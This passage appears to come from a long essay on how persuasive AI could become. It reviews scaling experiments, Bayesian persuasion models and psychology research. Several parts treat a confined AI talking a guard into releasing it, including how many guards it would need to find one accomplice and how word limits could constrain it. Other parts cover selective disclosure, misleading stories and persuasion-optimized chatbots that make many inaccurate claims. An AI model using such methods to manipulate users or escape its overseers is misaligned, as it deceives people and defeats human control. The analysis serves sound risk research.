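Models trained with more compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, were slightly more persuasive in conversation too. Compute varied by a factor of more than 60,000 across the 2025 models, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had all prepared for conversation in the same way, but only 0.32 points, indistinguishable from zero, among models that companies had refined by their own methods.

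That refinement, known as post-training, could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points. Based on the main trend, getting the same gain by increasing compute would take about 160 times as much.

The researchers also tried training models directly for persuasion. Using records of 56,283 conversations, they taught a model to predict how far a given reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. This is a modest version of the rehearsal that Mowshowitz imagines. The method raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, and made one small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were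 too similar for choosing among them to help much. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

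Chen and colleagues' tests of newer models give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are more persuasive. An earlier study by the same group had found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign advertising. In August 2025 the newer models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by 20 percentage points, clearly more than the 13.5 points for an advertisement. That suggests progress, although the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot usually wrote about 600 words. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in both experiments, even though its maker reported that it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge. A Claude model was the most persuasive in both, and Clark reports that Claude models also came first in the 2026 contest with human experts. Something in how Anthropic trains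 its models may make them persuasive, intentionally or not.

### Extending the trend

It is easy to continue the 2025 line. The best models then had an effect of about 10.6 points, so after *k* tenfold increases in compute the predicted effect is

$$10.6+1.59k.$$

The table also uses the steeper and flatter slopes from the same experiments.

| Increase in compute | Main trend (1.59) | Uniformly trained models (1.83) | Companies' own models (0.32) |
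|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12.2 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| 100 times | 13.8 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 times | 17.0 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| 100 million times | 23.3 | 25.2 | 13.2 |

On the main trend, an average shift of 50 points would take about 25 tenfold increases in computing, which is more than anyone is ever likely to achieve. Taken at face value, the trend implies that AI will become as persuasive as a very good campaigner but won't be able to control people's minds.

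I wouldn't take the line at face value. It relates persuasion to compute, but a superintelligence could come from better training methods rather than more compute alone. The two versions of GPT-4o show that such methods can change the result without any change in scale. The flattest slope in the table is for the models most like those people actually use, and given the statistical error, it could be anything from slightly negative to steeper than the main trend.

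All the models on the trend line also did much the same thing, arguing for a policy for a few minutes and then stopping. None could get to know someone over a year, set up a fake friend to back up its story, or choose when to make its request. If a more capable system does well because it does these things, the trend won't predict its success. The 2024 forecast failed in the same way, for a much smaller advance.

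The line could also overestimate how persuasive AI will become. Someone who starts at 40 can't move up by more than 60 points, so the line has to flatten eventually. It may flatten much sooner if, as some theories of communication hold, there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the cost of computing and people's reluctance to sit through long political conversations. Their data don't show where such a limit would be.

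### The limit set by reading speed

If AI persuades better than humans by delivering more text, its advantage should stop growing when people can't read any faster. Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute. In the 2026 experiments, the AI typically sent six or seven replies of 294 words, or about 1,900 words in all. Reading them takes about eight minutes of a typical 14-minute conversation, in which people also had to write their own messages. An AI that filled all 14 minutes with reading would deliver about 3,400 words, less than twice as many.

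The extra words would probably add little. At full speed the AI made about three times as many claims as it did when slowed, and gained 4.2 points. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the claims is then worth about

$$4.2\times\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(37/12)}\approx 2.6\text{ points}.$$

The AI could also make more claims in the same number of words. It made roughly one claim for every 52 words at full speed and one for every 28 when slowed. At one claim per 28 words, 3,400 words would contain about 120 claims and add a little over 4 points. This assumes that people would keep reading, but most would start to skim. Each extra claim also already seems to add less. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. At that rate, the slowed AI's effect should have fallen by 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it fell by 4.2.

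The most persuasive AI of 2026 may therefore already get most of the benefit of speed in a single short chat. An AI could still get more reading time by talking to someone every day, or reach more people by talking to a million at once. To be more persuasive within one short chat, it would have to choose its words better. The slowed AI, limited to 50 words every minute and a half, was as persuasive as debating champions who had prepared for weeks, but no more so. So far there is no sign that AI chooses its words better than the best humans do, and a superintelligence would need to do so to persuade far better than today's models in a conversation of the same length.

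The result also suggests that anyone guarding a confined AI could take the simple precaution of limiting how many words it writes. This would have eliminated the 2026 models' advantage over the debaters, though an AI that was better at choosing its words would lose less.

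## What formal models say about sophisticated, naive and mixed audiences

Experiments measure how well today's persuaders do with the people who sign up. Economists have built mathematical models that let them vary the audience and calculate the best result any persuader could get. The persuader in these models makes no mistakes, so the limits on what it can achieve would also apply to a superintelligence, as long as the audience behaved as the model assumes.

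### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who only wants to be right. The judge convicts if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Before seeing any evidence, both think the chance of guilt is 30%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic test to order, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows all this, including the prosecutor's motive.

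Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a less accurate test. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, the test implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

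No test can do better than this. Let *q* be the share of defendants the judge convicts. Her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 for each of them and at least 0 for the rest. However the test sorts the defendants, 30 in 100 are still guilty, so the beliefs of a judge who reasons correctly must average 0.3. Therefore

$$0.3\ge 0.5q,\quad\text{so}\quad q\le 0.6.$$

More generally, if the audience starts with a belief *p* and acts once that belief reaches a threshold *t*, the persuader's chance of success is at most *p*/*t*. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could not do better against such a judge with any other form of communication, even one that allowed lying.

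Half the people the judge convicts are innocent, but she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she had ignored the test and acquitted everyone. A rational audience can always ignore a message, so listening can't make it worse off on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, those people are probably not fully rational.

This limit on persuasion can be very low. If a guard thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing a confined AI would be safe, and would need to be 99% sure before releasing it, the AI's chance of success is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. Years of conversation wouldn't raise this maximum, because *p*/*t* also limits the chance that a rational person's belief will ever reach the threshold. The limit holds only if the guard is rational and understands how the AI chooses what to say.

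### Changing the judge

The three abilities that make up sophistication (following a message, checking it and allowing for the sender's motives) have different effects in the model.

| Judge | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|
| Can't follow the report | 0% |
| Follows it and takes it at face value | 100% |
| Follows it and allows for the prosecutor's motives | 60% |
| Does both, and discovers the truth herself in half of all cases | 45% |

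A judge who can't read the report never changes her mind. A judge who takes everything at face value will convict everyone if the prosecutor orders an investigation that always reports "guilty". The judge in the last row discovers the truth in half of cases. She convicts 30% of defendants in those cases and up to 60% in the others, for an average of up to 45%.

So persuasion requires some comprehension, while scepticism and checking limit it. People usually gain these abilities together, so what matters is the combined effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge of sophistication *s*, between 0 and 1, follows the report with probability *s*. If she follows it, she also allows for the prosecutor's motives with probability *s*. If the prosecutor can tell which kind of judge is sitting, the highest conviction rate is

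$$s(1-s)+cs^2,$$

where *c* is the limit for a fully rational judge. With *c* at 0.6, the rate rises all the way with sophistication, so the cleverest judge is also the easiest to persuade. But if only 10 defendants in 100 are guilty, *c* falls to 0.2. The rate then peaks at 31% for a judge with *s* = 0.625 and drops to 20% for the most sophisticated. In this toy model, moderately sophisticated people are the most persuadable whenever *c* is below a half, which is to say when the conclusion is fairly hard to believe.

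Naivety doesn't always help the persuader either. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) concerns situations like corporate consulting, where adviser and client care about different but connected parts of a problem and the client misjudges the connection. A client who overestimates how often both sides would want the same decision is easier to mislead, but one who underestimates it gets more honest advice than a rational client would, because the adviser has to work harder to be believed.

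### What silence gives away

Unlike the prosecutor, most sellers can hide a result once it exists. Another family of models allows sellers to withhold facts but not to lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently found that a sufficiently suspicious buyer can make such a seller reveal the truth.

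In a simple example, five people are selling lawnmowers worth £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500. A buyer who hears nothing about a mower might offer the average, £300. The owners of the £400 and £500 mowers can get more by proving what theirs are worth, so they do. The buyer now expects any undescribed mower to be one of the three worst, worth £200 on average, so the owner of the £300 mower proves its worth too. That lowers the average for undescribed mowers to £150, so the owner of the £200 mower does the same. Only the worst mower is left undescribed, and the buyer can infer that it is worth £100. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

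A naive buyer, who keeps offering £300 for any undescribed mower, breaks this chain. The owners of the two worst mowers say nothing, and the buyer overpays by £100 or £200. Big Think makes the same point about real consumers, who sometimes don't realise that a business may publish good news and withhold the rest.

The result also depends on buyers knowing when a seller is hiding something. If some sellers have never tested their mowers, a seller who says nothing may have no test results to hide. People talking to an AI that knows far more than they do would rarely be able to tell what it had left out.

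Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither side gains by changing its approach, the seller reports the most favourable facts up to that limit. The buyer assumes that no unreported fact is more favourable than the weakest reported one. This case is closer to a conversation with an AI. If there are 1,000 true and checkable facts about a pension scheme and a reader can absorb 30, the AI can pick the 30 that best suit its purposes without lying. A sceptical reader will discount them correctly but still miss most of the facts, while a naive reader will take them as a fair sample.

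A sceptic who can make a binding promise does better. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in passing that an audience can force full disclosure by committing itself to the persuader's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains. If the judge were bound to acquit unless guilt was certain, the prosecutor's best choice would be the test that reveals everything, and the judge would convict only the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. But if no evidence could ever be conclusive, the judge would have to acquit everyone, including the murderers. Cegłowski's advice to shut the door on strange visitors has a similar logic and a similar drawback.

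### New stories about old facts

New information persuades the judge and the mower buyer. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who add no information and only offer an interpretation of facts the audience already knows.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose the truth is that one fixed chance of success applies to all five, and that the investor begins by thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The standard formula then predicts that the sixth company will succeed with probability

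$$\frac{3+1}{5+2}\approx 57\%.$$

A persuader who wants the investment says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under this story, the predicted chance of success is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

The investor doesn't simply trust the persuader. They compare how well the two stories explain the record, as a careful statistician might. If one fixed chance governs everything, the probability of exactly this sequence is

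$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac{1}{60}\approx 1.7\%.$$

If the chance was drawn afresh after the second failure, it is

$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta\times\int_0^1\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac13\times\frac14\approx 8.3\%.$$

The false story explains the record five times better, so the investor adopts it, forgetting that the persuader saw the record before choosing the story. Careful reasoners make this mistake too. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that experimental economists began publicly registering their hypotheses in advance only fairly recently, and that even statisticians who understand the problem find it hard to correct for.

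Persuasion is still limited, because a story that would change people's beliefs a great deal has to imply that the facts were unlikely, which makes it a poor explanation of them. A persuader can't convince anyone that a basketball player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw, since lots of players do that. If *p* is the audience's starting belief in some conclusion and *f* is the probability of the facts under their own explanation, the persuader can raise the belief to at most *p*/*f*. This limit is loose for the investor, whose own explanation gives the facts a probability of only 1/60. If the investor would consider any story, the persuader could raise the prediction to 99%.

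People are therefore most open to a new interpretation where their own explanations fit the facts worst. More facts can make persuasion easier, because a long and ambiguous record offers more patterns to choose from. A persuader could arrange the small kindnesses and slights of a long marriage into a story of devotion or of contempt, and either may fit better than the person's own view that "people have moods". The persuader may not even need to know the facts. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who supply several interpretations in advance to cover whatever the audience later observes. For example, a fortune-teller could say that a good week will prove the charm works, and that a bad week will prove how much worse things would have been without it.

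Ordinary suspicion protects people less here than in the courtroom. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when an audience demands a better fit to the data from persuaders with a known bias, some misleading persuasion still works, and the audience becomes less responsive to facts in general. The sophisticated audience in *Causal Persuasion* (2026) follows a stricter rule and accepts a claim that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every alternative. That rule would stop most misleading stories, but it would also reject most everyday causal claims, including true ones.

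Rival persuaders don't necessarily bring out the truth either. If one persuader wants the investor to invest and another doesn't, and the investor will consider any story, the only stable outcome is a prediction of 50%, as if the entrepreneur had no record at all. Each side can undercut the other with a story that makes the record look inevitable, and the investor can learn nothing from a record that was bound to happen. This is a problem for the hope, discussed earlier, that AI advisers will protect people from a manipulative AI. The most protective adviser in the model has to be willing to say things that aren't strictly true. If the adviser always gives the true explanation, the persuader can still raise the investor's prediction to 99% in this example. If the adviser instead looks for the best-fitting story that leads to the correct belief, the persuader can raise it only to 76%.

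### One message for two judges

As an example of a mixed audience, suppose two judges try the same defendant separately. Both initially think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, but one convicts at 50% and the other only at 75%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible.

If the prosecutor can order a different test for each judge and report to them privately, the earlier limit applies to each in turn. The expected number of convictions is

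$$\frac{0.3}{0.5}+\frac{0.3}{0.75}=0.6+0.4=1.0.$$

If both judges see the same report, they end up with the same belief, *μ*. Below 0.5, neither convicts. From 0.5 up to 0.75, only the lenient judge does, and from 0.75 both do. The number of convictions is therefore never more than (8/3)*μ*, and because *μ* must still average 0.3, the expected number is at most

$$\frac83\times 0.3=0.8.$$

The prosecutor achieves this with a test that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 10 of the innocent ones, which satisfies both judges 40% of the time. With a single message, the prosecutor does better by aiming at the stricter judge and giving up some easy convictions from the lenient one.

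When the judges differ in how much evidence they require, the prosecutor who can't speak to them separately loses a fifth of the convictions. The loss grows slowly as the audience becomes more varied. With ten judges whose thresholds run from 50% to 95% in steps of five points, private reports yield about 4.3 convictions and a public one about 3.2. A persuader who can talk to each person alone avoids this loss. The experiments on personalisation discussed later show how much of this theoretical gain anyone has achieved.

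Messages stay private only if the recipients don't compare them. If the strict judge's 40 defendants are among the lenient judge's 60, the other 20 are all innocent, and the lenient judge could learn this by asking her colleague.

The same message can also persuade one person and dissuade another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants two clients, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund with high past returns. Each will buy if they think it at least 50% likely to be a good fund. Pat starts at 20% and Oscar at 40%, and each has their own explanation of the returns. The broker can persuade both with separate stories, but no shared story works. Oscar's explanation already fits well, so to beat it the broker has to say that even 40% of bad funds have high returns. Pat believes this too, but it makes high returns weak evidence of a good fund, so Pat's belief rises only to 38%. If Pat had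 started at 25%, Pat would have bought the fund without any persuasion, and the story meant for Oscar would have talked Pat out of it.

How much private messages help also depends on how many people the persuader needs. If both judges must convict, privacy gains nothing, because they can't both convict more often than the strict judge does, which is at most 40% of the time. If one conviction is enough, privacy helps a lot. Suppose three judges each convict when a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor gives each judge a test that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and a different 30 of the 70 innocent ones, with some overlap. Together the tests implicate all 100 defendants, so at least one judge convicts each defendant, even though all three judges are rational and know what the prosecutor wants.

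In general, the number of people needed to make one success certain is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{t}{1-t},$$

rounded up. For people like the guard, who start at 1% and need to be 99% sure, it is 9,801. That is a lot of guards but not a lot of emails. Even perfect rationality, then, offers little protection against an AI that needs one accomplice and doesn't care who it is.

In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) work out the best private messages for more general versions of both problems. When an extra convert is worth more if there are already many others, as in a vote that must be unanimous, the persuader should try to win people over in the same cases. Arieli and Babichenko also identify when a public message does just as well. According to *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016), a computer can find the best private messages quickly if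 only the number of converts matters. If it also matters who they are, even getting close to the best plan can be too hard to compute.

So far the persuader and the audience have started from the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies what happens when they openly disagree. In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The bureaucrat expects 1.7 but the politician expects only 1.1, so the politician thinks a full trial of the project would probably reduce effort. He could instead run a trial that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5, and otherwise it rises to 1.83. The bureaucrat gives the second result a 60% chance, so he expects his effort to stay at 1.7 on average. The politician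 gives it a 90% chance, so he expects an average of 1.8.

Alonso and Câmara show that, in a broad class of such problems with at least three possible states of the world, the persuader can gain from almost any disagreement, even if the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Disagreement also qualifies the ceiling of *p*/*t*, because that ceiling is a probability based on the audience's own beliefs. If the prosecutor knew that 60 defendants in 100 were guilty while the judge still assumed 30, the judge would convict about 77 under the original test.

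### A setting in which anything can win

In a forum discussion about AI and manipulation, one participant proposed a formal test for settings in which people talk to an AI. By this test, a setting in which the AI could convince any person of any belief doesn't limit the AI's power and probably doesn't track the truth.

If an AI can always convince someone that a bridge is safe, whether or not it is, then their being convinced is no evidence of the bridge's safety. This applies to the judge who takes reports at face value, but not to a rational judge, who can be convinced at most *p*/*t* of the time.

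The same participant had compared a quiet twenty-minute chat, which most people consider fair, with haranguing a mob or depriving someone of sleep for days. They worried that an AI might get the results of the harsher methods with only the quiet chat. A list of forbidden methods would miss this, but judging a setting by what it can make people believe would catch it. Researchers could try a modest version of that test by having the same AI argue for and against a claim with a known answer, then checking whether it is more persuasive when it argues for the truth.

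Another participant pointed out that the test works in only one direction, because an AI that can't convince people of everything may still be able to convince them of the few falsehoods it needs.

### What the models leave out

Kamenica (2019) says the work that followed the prosecutor example concerns people who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. But few people understand how a language model produces its answers. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) suggested using the theory to study the risks of persuasive AI. One reply was that the theory assumes an expert who is bound to tell the truth, and that getting an AI to tell the truth is the harder problem. Another was that an AI might get the judge to do something other than weigh evidence. Researchers have nevertheless begun using the framework to evaluate AI, as in *Towards Strategic Persuasion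 with Language Models* (2025).

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can't change what the judge wants, so the model excludes threats, bribes, fear and affection. If fear made the judge willing to convict at a 30% probability of guilt instead of 50%, the prosecutor would get a conviction every time without producing any evidence.

The judge in the model also never gets tired. A real guard may reason carefully at nine in the morning but just want the argument to end by five, while an AI can keep going. The closest thing to fatigue in these models is Milgrom's buyer, who can take in only a few facts but at least knows that limit.

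Trust built up over time is even harder to fit into these models. The factory manager whose AI adviser has been right about 500 orders has good evidence that it is competent. But a dishonest adviser waiting for order 501 would have given the same advice until then, so the record wouldn't make a perfectly rational manager any surer that the adviser isn't planning to deceive them. Most people would become much surer, and would move from allowing for the adviser's motives towards taking its reports at face value.

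## Evidence on whether sophisticated people are easier or harder to persuade

In the judge model, comprehension makes people easier to persuade and suspicion makes them harder to persuade. The psychologist William McGuire proposed a similar division for real audiences in 1968. He argued that a message changes someone's mind only if they first receive it, by paying attention to it and understanding it, and then yield to it. A tax adviser's letter can fail because the client stops reading at the second paragraph, or because the client understands all of it but distrusts the scheme it proposes.

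### Reception and yielding

A trait such as intelligence can push the two steps in opposite directions. Suppose that someone of sophistication *s*, between 0 and 1, receives a message with probability *s* and, having received it, yields with probability 1 − *s*. The chance that it changes their mind is

$$s(1-s),$$

which is highest, at 25%, when *s* is 0.5. (This is the earlier formula for the judge with *c* set to 0, so that a judge who both understands and allows for motives never convicts.) The least sophisticated people miss the message and the most sophisticated reject it, so the people in the middle move most.

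If the persuader can write for any reader, as a language model more or less can, then everyone receives the message. The chance of a change is then 1 − *s*, which is highest for the least sophisticated people.

| Sophistication | One message for everyone | A version each reader understands | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 90% | 81 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 70% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
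| 0.7 | 21% | 30% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% | 1 |

If people are spread evenly along the scale, the share who change their minds rises from a sixth to a half, with nearly all of the increase coming from people in the lower half of the scale.

More generally, if someone receives a message with probability *r* and yields with probability *y*, making sure they understand it raises the chance of success from *ry* to *y*, a gain of

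$$(1-r)y.$$

So matching a message to the reader's level helps when the reader doesn't understand it but would accept it if they did. It doesn't help with people who already understand the message or who would reject it once they did. The formula also assumes that rewriting a message doesn't change *y*, but it may. Simplifying an argument can remove the step that made it convincing, and simplifying a fraud may make it easier to detect.

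Most messages fall between the two columns. If reception is *s*ᵃ instead of *s*, the most persuadable people are those at

$$s=\frac{a}{a+1}.$$

That is 0.25 for an easy slogan, with *a* at 1/3, and 0.75 for a dense technical paper, with *a* at 3. Both intuitions about superintelligence fit this model. People who think of dogs and cats imagine a message that nobody at the bottom of the scale can receive, while those who think of confidence tricksters imagine one that everybody can.

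### Intelligence and political awareness

In 1992 the psychologists Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood published a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability*, which found that more intelligent people were harder to influence. McGuire's hump did appear for self-esteem, as people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem.

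The result for intelligence matches the right-hand version of the example. Experimenters usually write messages that their participants can follow, so reception is high for everyone and differences in yielding determine who is persuaded. An AI that writes clearly for each reader would create similar conditions outside the laboratory. But the persuaders in these experiments were human, and the pattern of yielding might be different for a persuader with much better arguments.

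Election campaigns are a better place to look for the hump, because many voters never hear the message. In *Information Flow and the Stability of Partisan Attitudes* (1962), the political scientist Philip Converse explained that moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade because they follow a campaign closely enough to hear its messages but know too little to resist them. John Zaller extended this model in *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990) and used it to explain why long-serving members of the US Congress win by huge margins against weak opponents but lose that advantage when a serious challenger appears. On Converse's reasoning, a weak challenger's message reaches mainly the voters best able to resist it.

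Zaller then built a wider theory of public opinion around the same two steps. Politically aware people, who follow politics and know about it, receive more messages but are also better at noticing and rejecting those that conflict with their values. In *Tests of the one-message model*, Zaller (1992) argued that the pattern of opinion change depends on how intense the message is and how familiar the issue is. Awareness should matter less when the message is widespread and the issue is familiar, because even people who ignore the news will hear the message and know which side they are on.

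*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested Zaller's theory on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States. It used interviews with 3,609 voters, spread over the 47 days of the campaign. As the first step of the theory predicts, 65% of the most aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third.

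Awareness made little difference to the second step, how people responded to the arguments once they had heard them. Among people who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at bringing their opinion of the agreement into line with their party and general outlook. Dobrzynska and Blais also estimated that, among people inclined against the agreement, the probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 for the most aware.

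One election can't settle the matter, though Dobrzynska and Blais report that Paul Goren found broadly similar results in thirteen other cases. They also point out that the theory's predictions depend on whether a message counts as intense and familiar, and nobody has defined those terms exactly. If a prediction fails, a defender can usually say afterwards that the conditions were wrong.

Enns (2007) raised another challenge in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, where he proposed that opinion responds to the proportion of messages people receive on each side, rather than the number. If 60% of the coverage favours a war, a news addict might hear 60 arguments for it and 40 against, while a casual viewer hears six for and four against. The balance is the same, so the opinions of heavy and light news consumers should move in parallel. Enns tested this on American opinion about Vietnam and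 defence spending.

A private conversation with an AI breaks that symmetry. Suppose a casual viewer and a news addict have each heard equal numbers of arguments for and against the war, and the AI then gives each of them ten more in favor. The share of arguments in favor rises from five of ten to 15 of 20, or 75%, for the casual viewer, but only from 50 of 100 to 60 of 110, or 55%, for the news addict. Even if the two are equally clever, the addict's share moves less because the addict had already heard more arguments. An AI that talked to the addict every day for a year could still outweigh them.

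Zaller later reconsidered why well-informed people resist persuasion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he kept his core model but noted that the best-informed Americans' opinions divide neatly by party. Among the top quarter for political knowledge in a 2008 survey, 73% of those who did not support higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who did. He questioned whether linking the two issues was sophisticated, and suspected that many of these people weren't thinking for themselves. But he acknowledged that the data can't rule out that informed people reason independently from shared values to the same conclusions.

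If Zaller's suspicion is right, much of this resistance is party loyalty. It would protect a reader against an AI that argued openly for the other party's policy, but not necessarily against one that presented the same policy as what the reader's own side had always believed. A less informed reader might not notice which side the policy was linked to.

### When careful thought helps the persuader

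Under the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, sophistication doesn't always reduce yielding, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above. When people are motivated and able to think about the arguments in a message, which the model calls "elaboration", they follow the "central route", and their opinion depends mostly on how good the arguments seem. Otherwise, they follow the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

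Thinking more about an argument should make it more persuasive if it is strong and less persuasive if it is weak. A sophisticated audience should therefore be easier to persuade than a naive one when the case is good, and harder when it is bad.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the two routes on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recording that argued for a compulsory exam in the final year. Half believed the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it would affect them, and half believed it might be introduced in ten years. Half heard eight strong arguments, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The others heard eight weak ones, for example that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic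 job. The researchers also attributed the arguments either to a class at a local high school or to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

Students who would have to sit the exam were influenced more by the quality of the arguments, while those who wouldn't were influenced more by the source. The professor was clearly more persuasive than the schoolchildren only among students who wouldn't sit the exam. Each combination of conditions had only about 18 students, but Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Strong arguments had more effect when people were involved with the product, and sports celebrities had more effect when they weren't.

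These experiments varied how much people cared, not how sophisticated they were. A very able student with nothing at stake may not listen closely to the recording. The prediction about sophisticated people therefore depends on the further assumption that ability affects persuasion in the same way as motivation.

A bigger difficulty is how Petty and colleagues defined "strong" arguments. They tried arguments out on other students, then classed those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts as strong and those that prompted mostly objections as weak. It is therefore not very surprising that students who think harder respond better to the strong ones. According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, this method also mixes up an argument's strength with its valence, which is roughly how attractive a consequence it promises. Careful listeners may have responded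 partly to a more attractive consequence rather than to better reasoning.

An argument doesn't have to be true to be strong in either sense. A persuader that could test or simulate enough arguments would find some strong ones for a false conclusion, and according to the model, careful readers would be especially responsive to them. In the worked example, yielding might then be the same for everyone, or even rise with *s*. If it were 60% at every level and reception were still *s*, the most sophisticated people would be the easiest to persuade. Thinking hard protects people against bad arguments they can recognise as bad, but a doctor who reads a well-faked clinical trial may be more likely to be misled than a patient who never opens it.

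Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubted that there are two routes to persuasion. They argued that a speaker's expertise and a speaker's arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from either in the same way. In the usual experiments, the information about the source was short and simple and the arguments were long, so people who weren't trying used only the information about the source. On this view, careful audiences differ from careless ones in how much difficult evidence they can handle, whether it is about the speaker or the subject. An AI's track record might be as hard to assess as any argument it makes.

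### Prior knowledge and AI

In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the audience changed the AI's lead. Only people's initial opinion and how much they already knew about the issue clearly did. The AI led by 7.0 points at a lower level of knowledge and by 5.4 at a higher one.

The AI's lead over the humans was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 points among well-informed people. This doesn't show that well-informed people were harder for the AI to persuade, because each lead is the difference between two effects. Suppose the humans moved less informed people by 8 points, so the AI moved them by 15. If the humans moved well-informed people by 10 points, the AI moved them by 15.4, slightly more than it moved less informed people. If the humans moved well-informed people by only 4 points, the AI moved them by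 9.4, much less than 15.

The smaller lead fits the idea that the AI wins by supplying more facts, because a well-informed person has already heard some of them. The AI still had an advantage with people who knew more about the issue. However, the participants were ordinary survey-takers discussing things like the pension age, so "higher" knowledge probably means something like following the news. An actuary would be much harder to persuade about pensions, but might be no harder than anyone else to persuade about the Parthenon Marbles.

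Participants also rated how much they felt their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. If a large group of well-informed people had been catching the false claims, this correlation should have been higher. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

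Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether the AI was more persuasive because its long, instant replies gave people less chance to think of objections than the humans' shorter, slower ones. Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that opinions formed with little thought fade faster, but months later the share of the AI's effect that remained was at least as large as the humans' share. This is evidence against the explanation, though not very strong evidence, because so little of the humans' effect was left by then that their share is hard to estimate.

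### Language models persuading language models

Researchers can't vary a person's sophistication at will, and they have no persuader far above human intelligence to test. When they use language models as both persuader and target, they can vary the ability of each.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models try to persuade each other in pairs. Some could run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. On multiple-choice exam questions, the persuader argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers kept only cases in which the audience model had started with the right one. On matters of opinion, the persuader tried to shift the audience model's stance.

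Weaker models were persuaded more often, regardless of who was arguing with them. Making the persuader more capable had a much smaller effect. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar imbalance in tests using moral dilemmas with no clear answer. Across eight models, susceptibility varied far more than the ability to persuade, and the two most susceptible models changed their original choice in almost half of the scenarios.

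A wide gap in ability helped the persuader much more when it came from a weak audience than when it came from a strong persuader. This counts against the comparison with dogs, since simpler minds were easier to persuade. It also gives some support to the view that a persuader's intelligence has diminishing returns.

The persuader's ability mattered more in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, where larger persuaders did significantly better. The audience was always the same small model, and adapting over three rounds worked considerably better than sending one message. Zhao and colleagues found that the persuader's ability mattered little, but they limit this finding to simple questions. A more capable persuader may have little to add on an exam question with four possible answers, and more in an exchange where it can plan.

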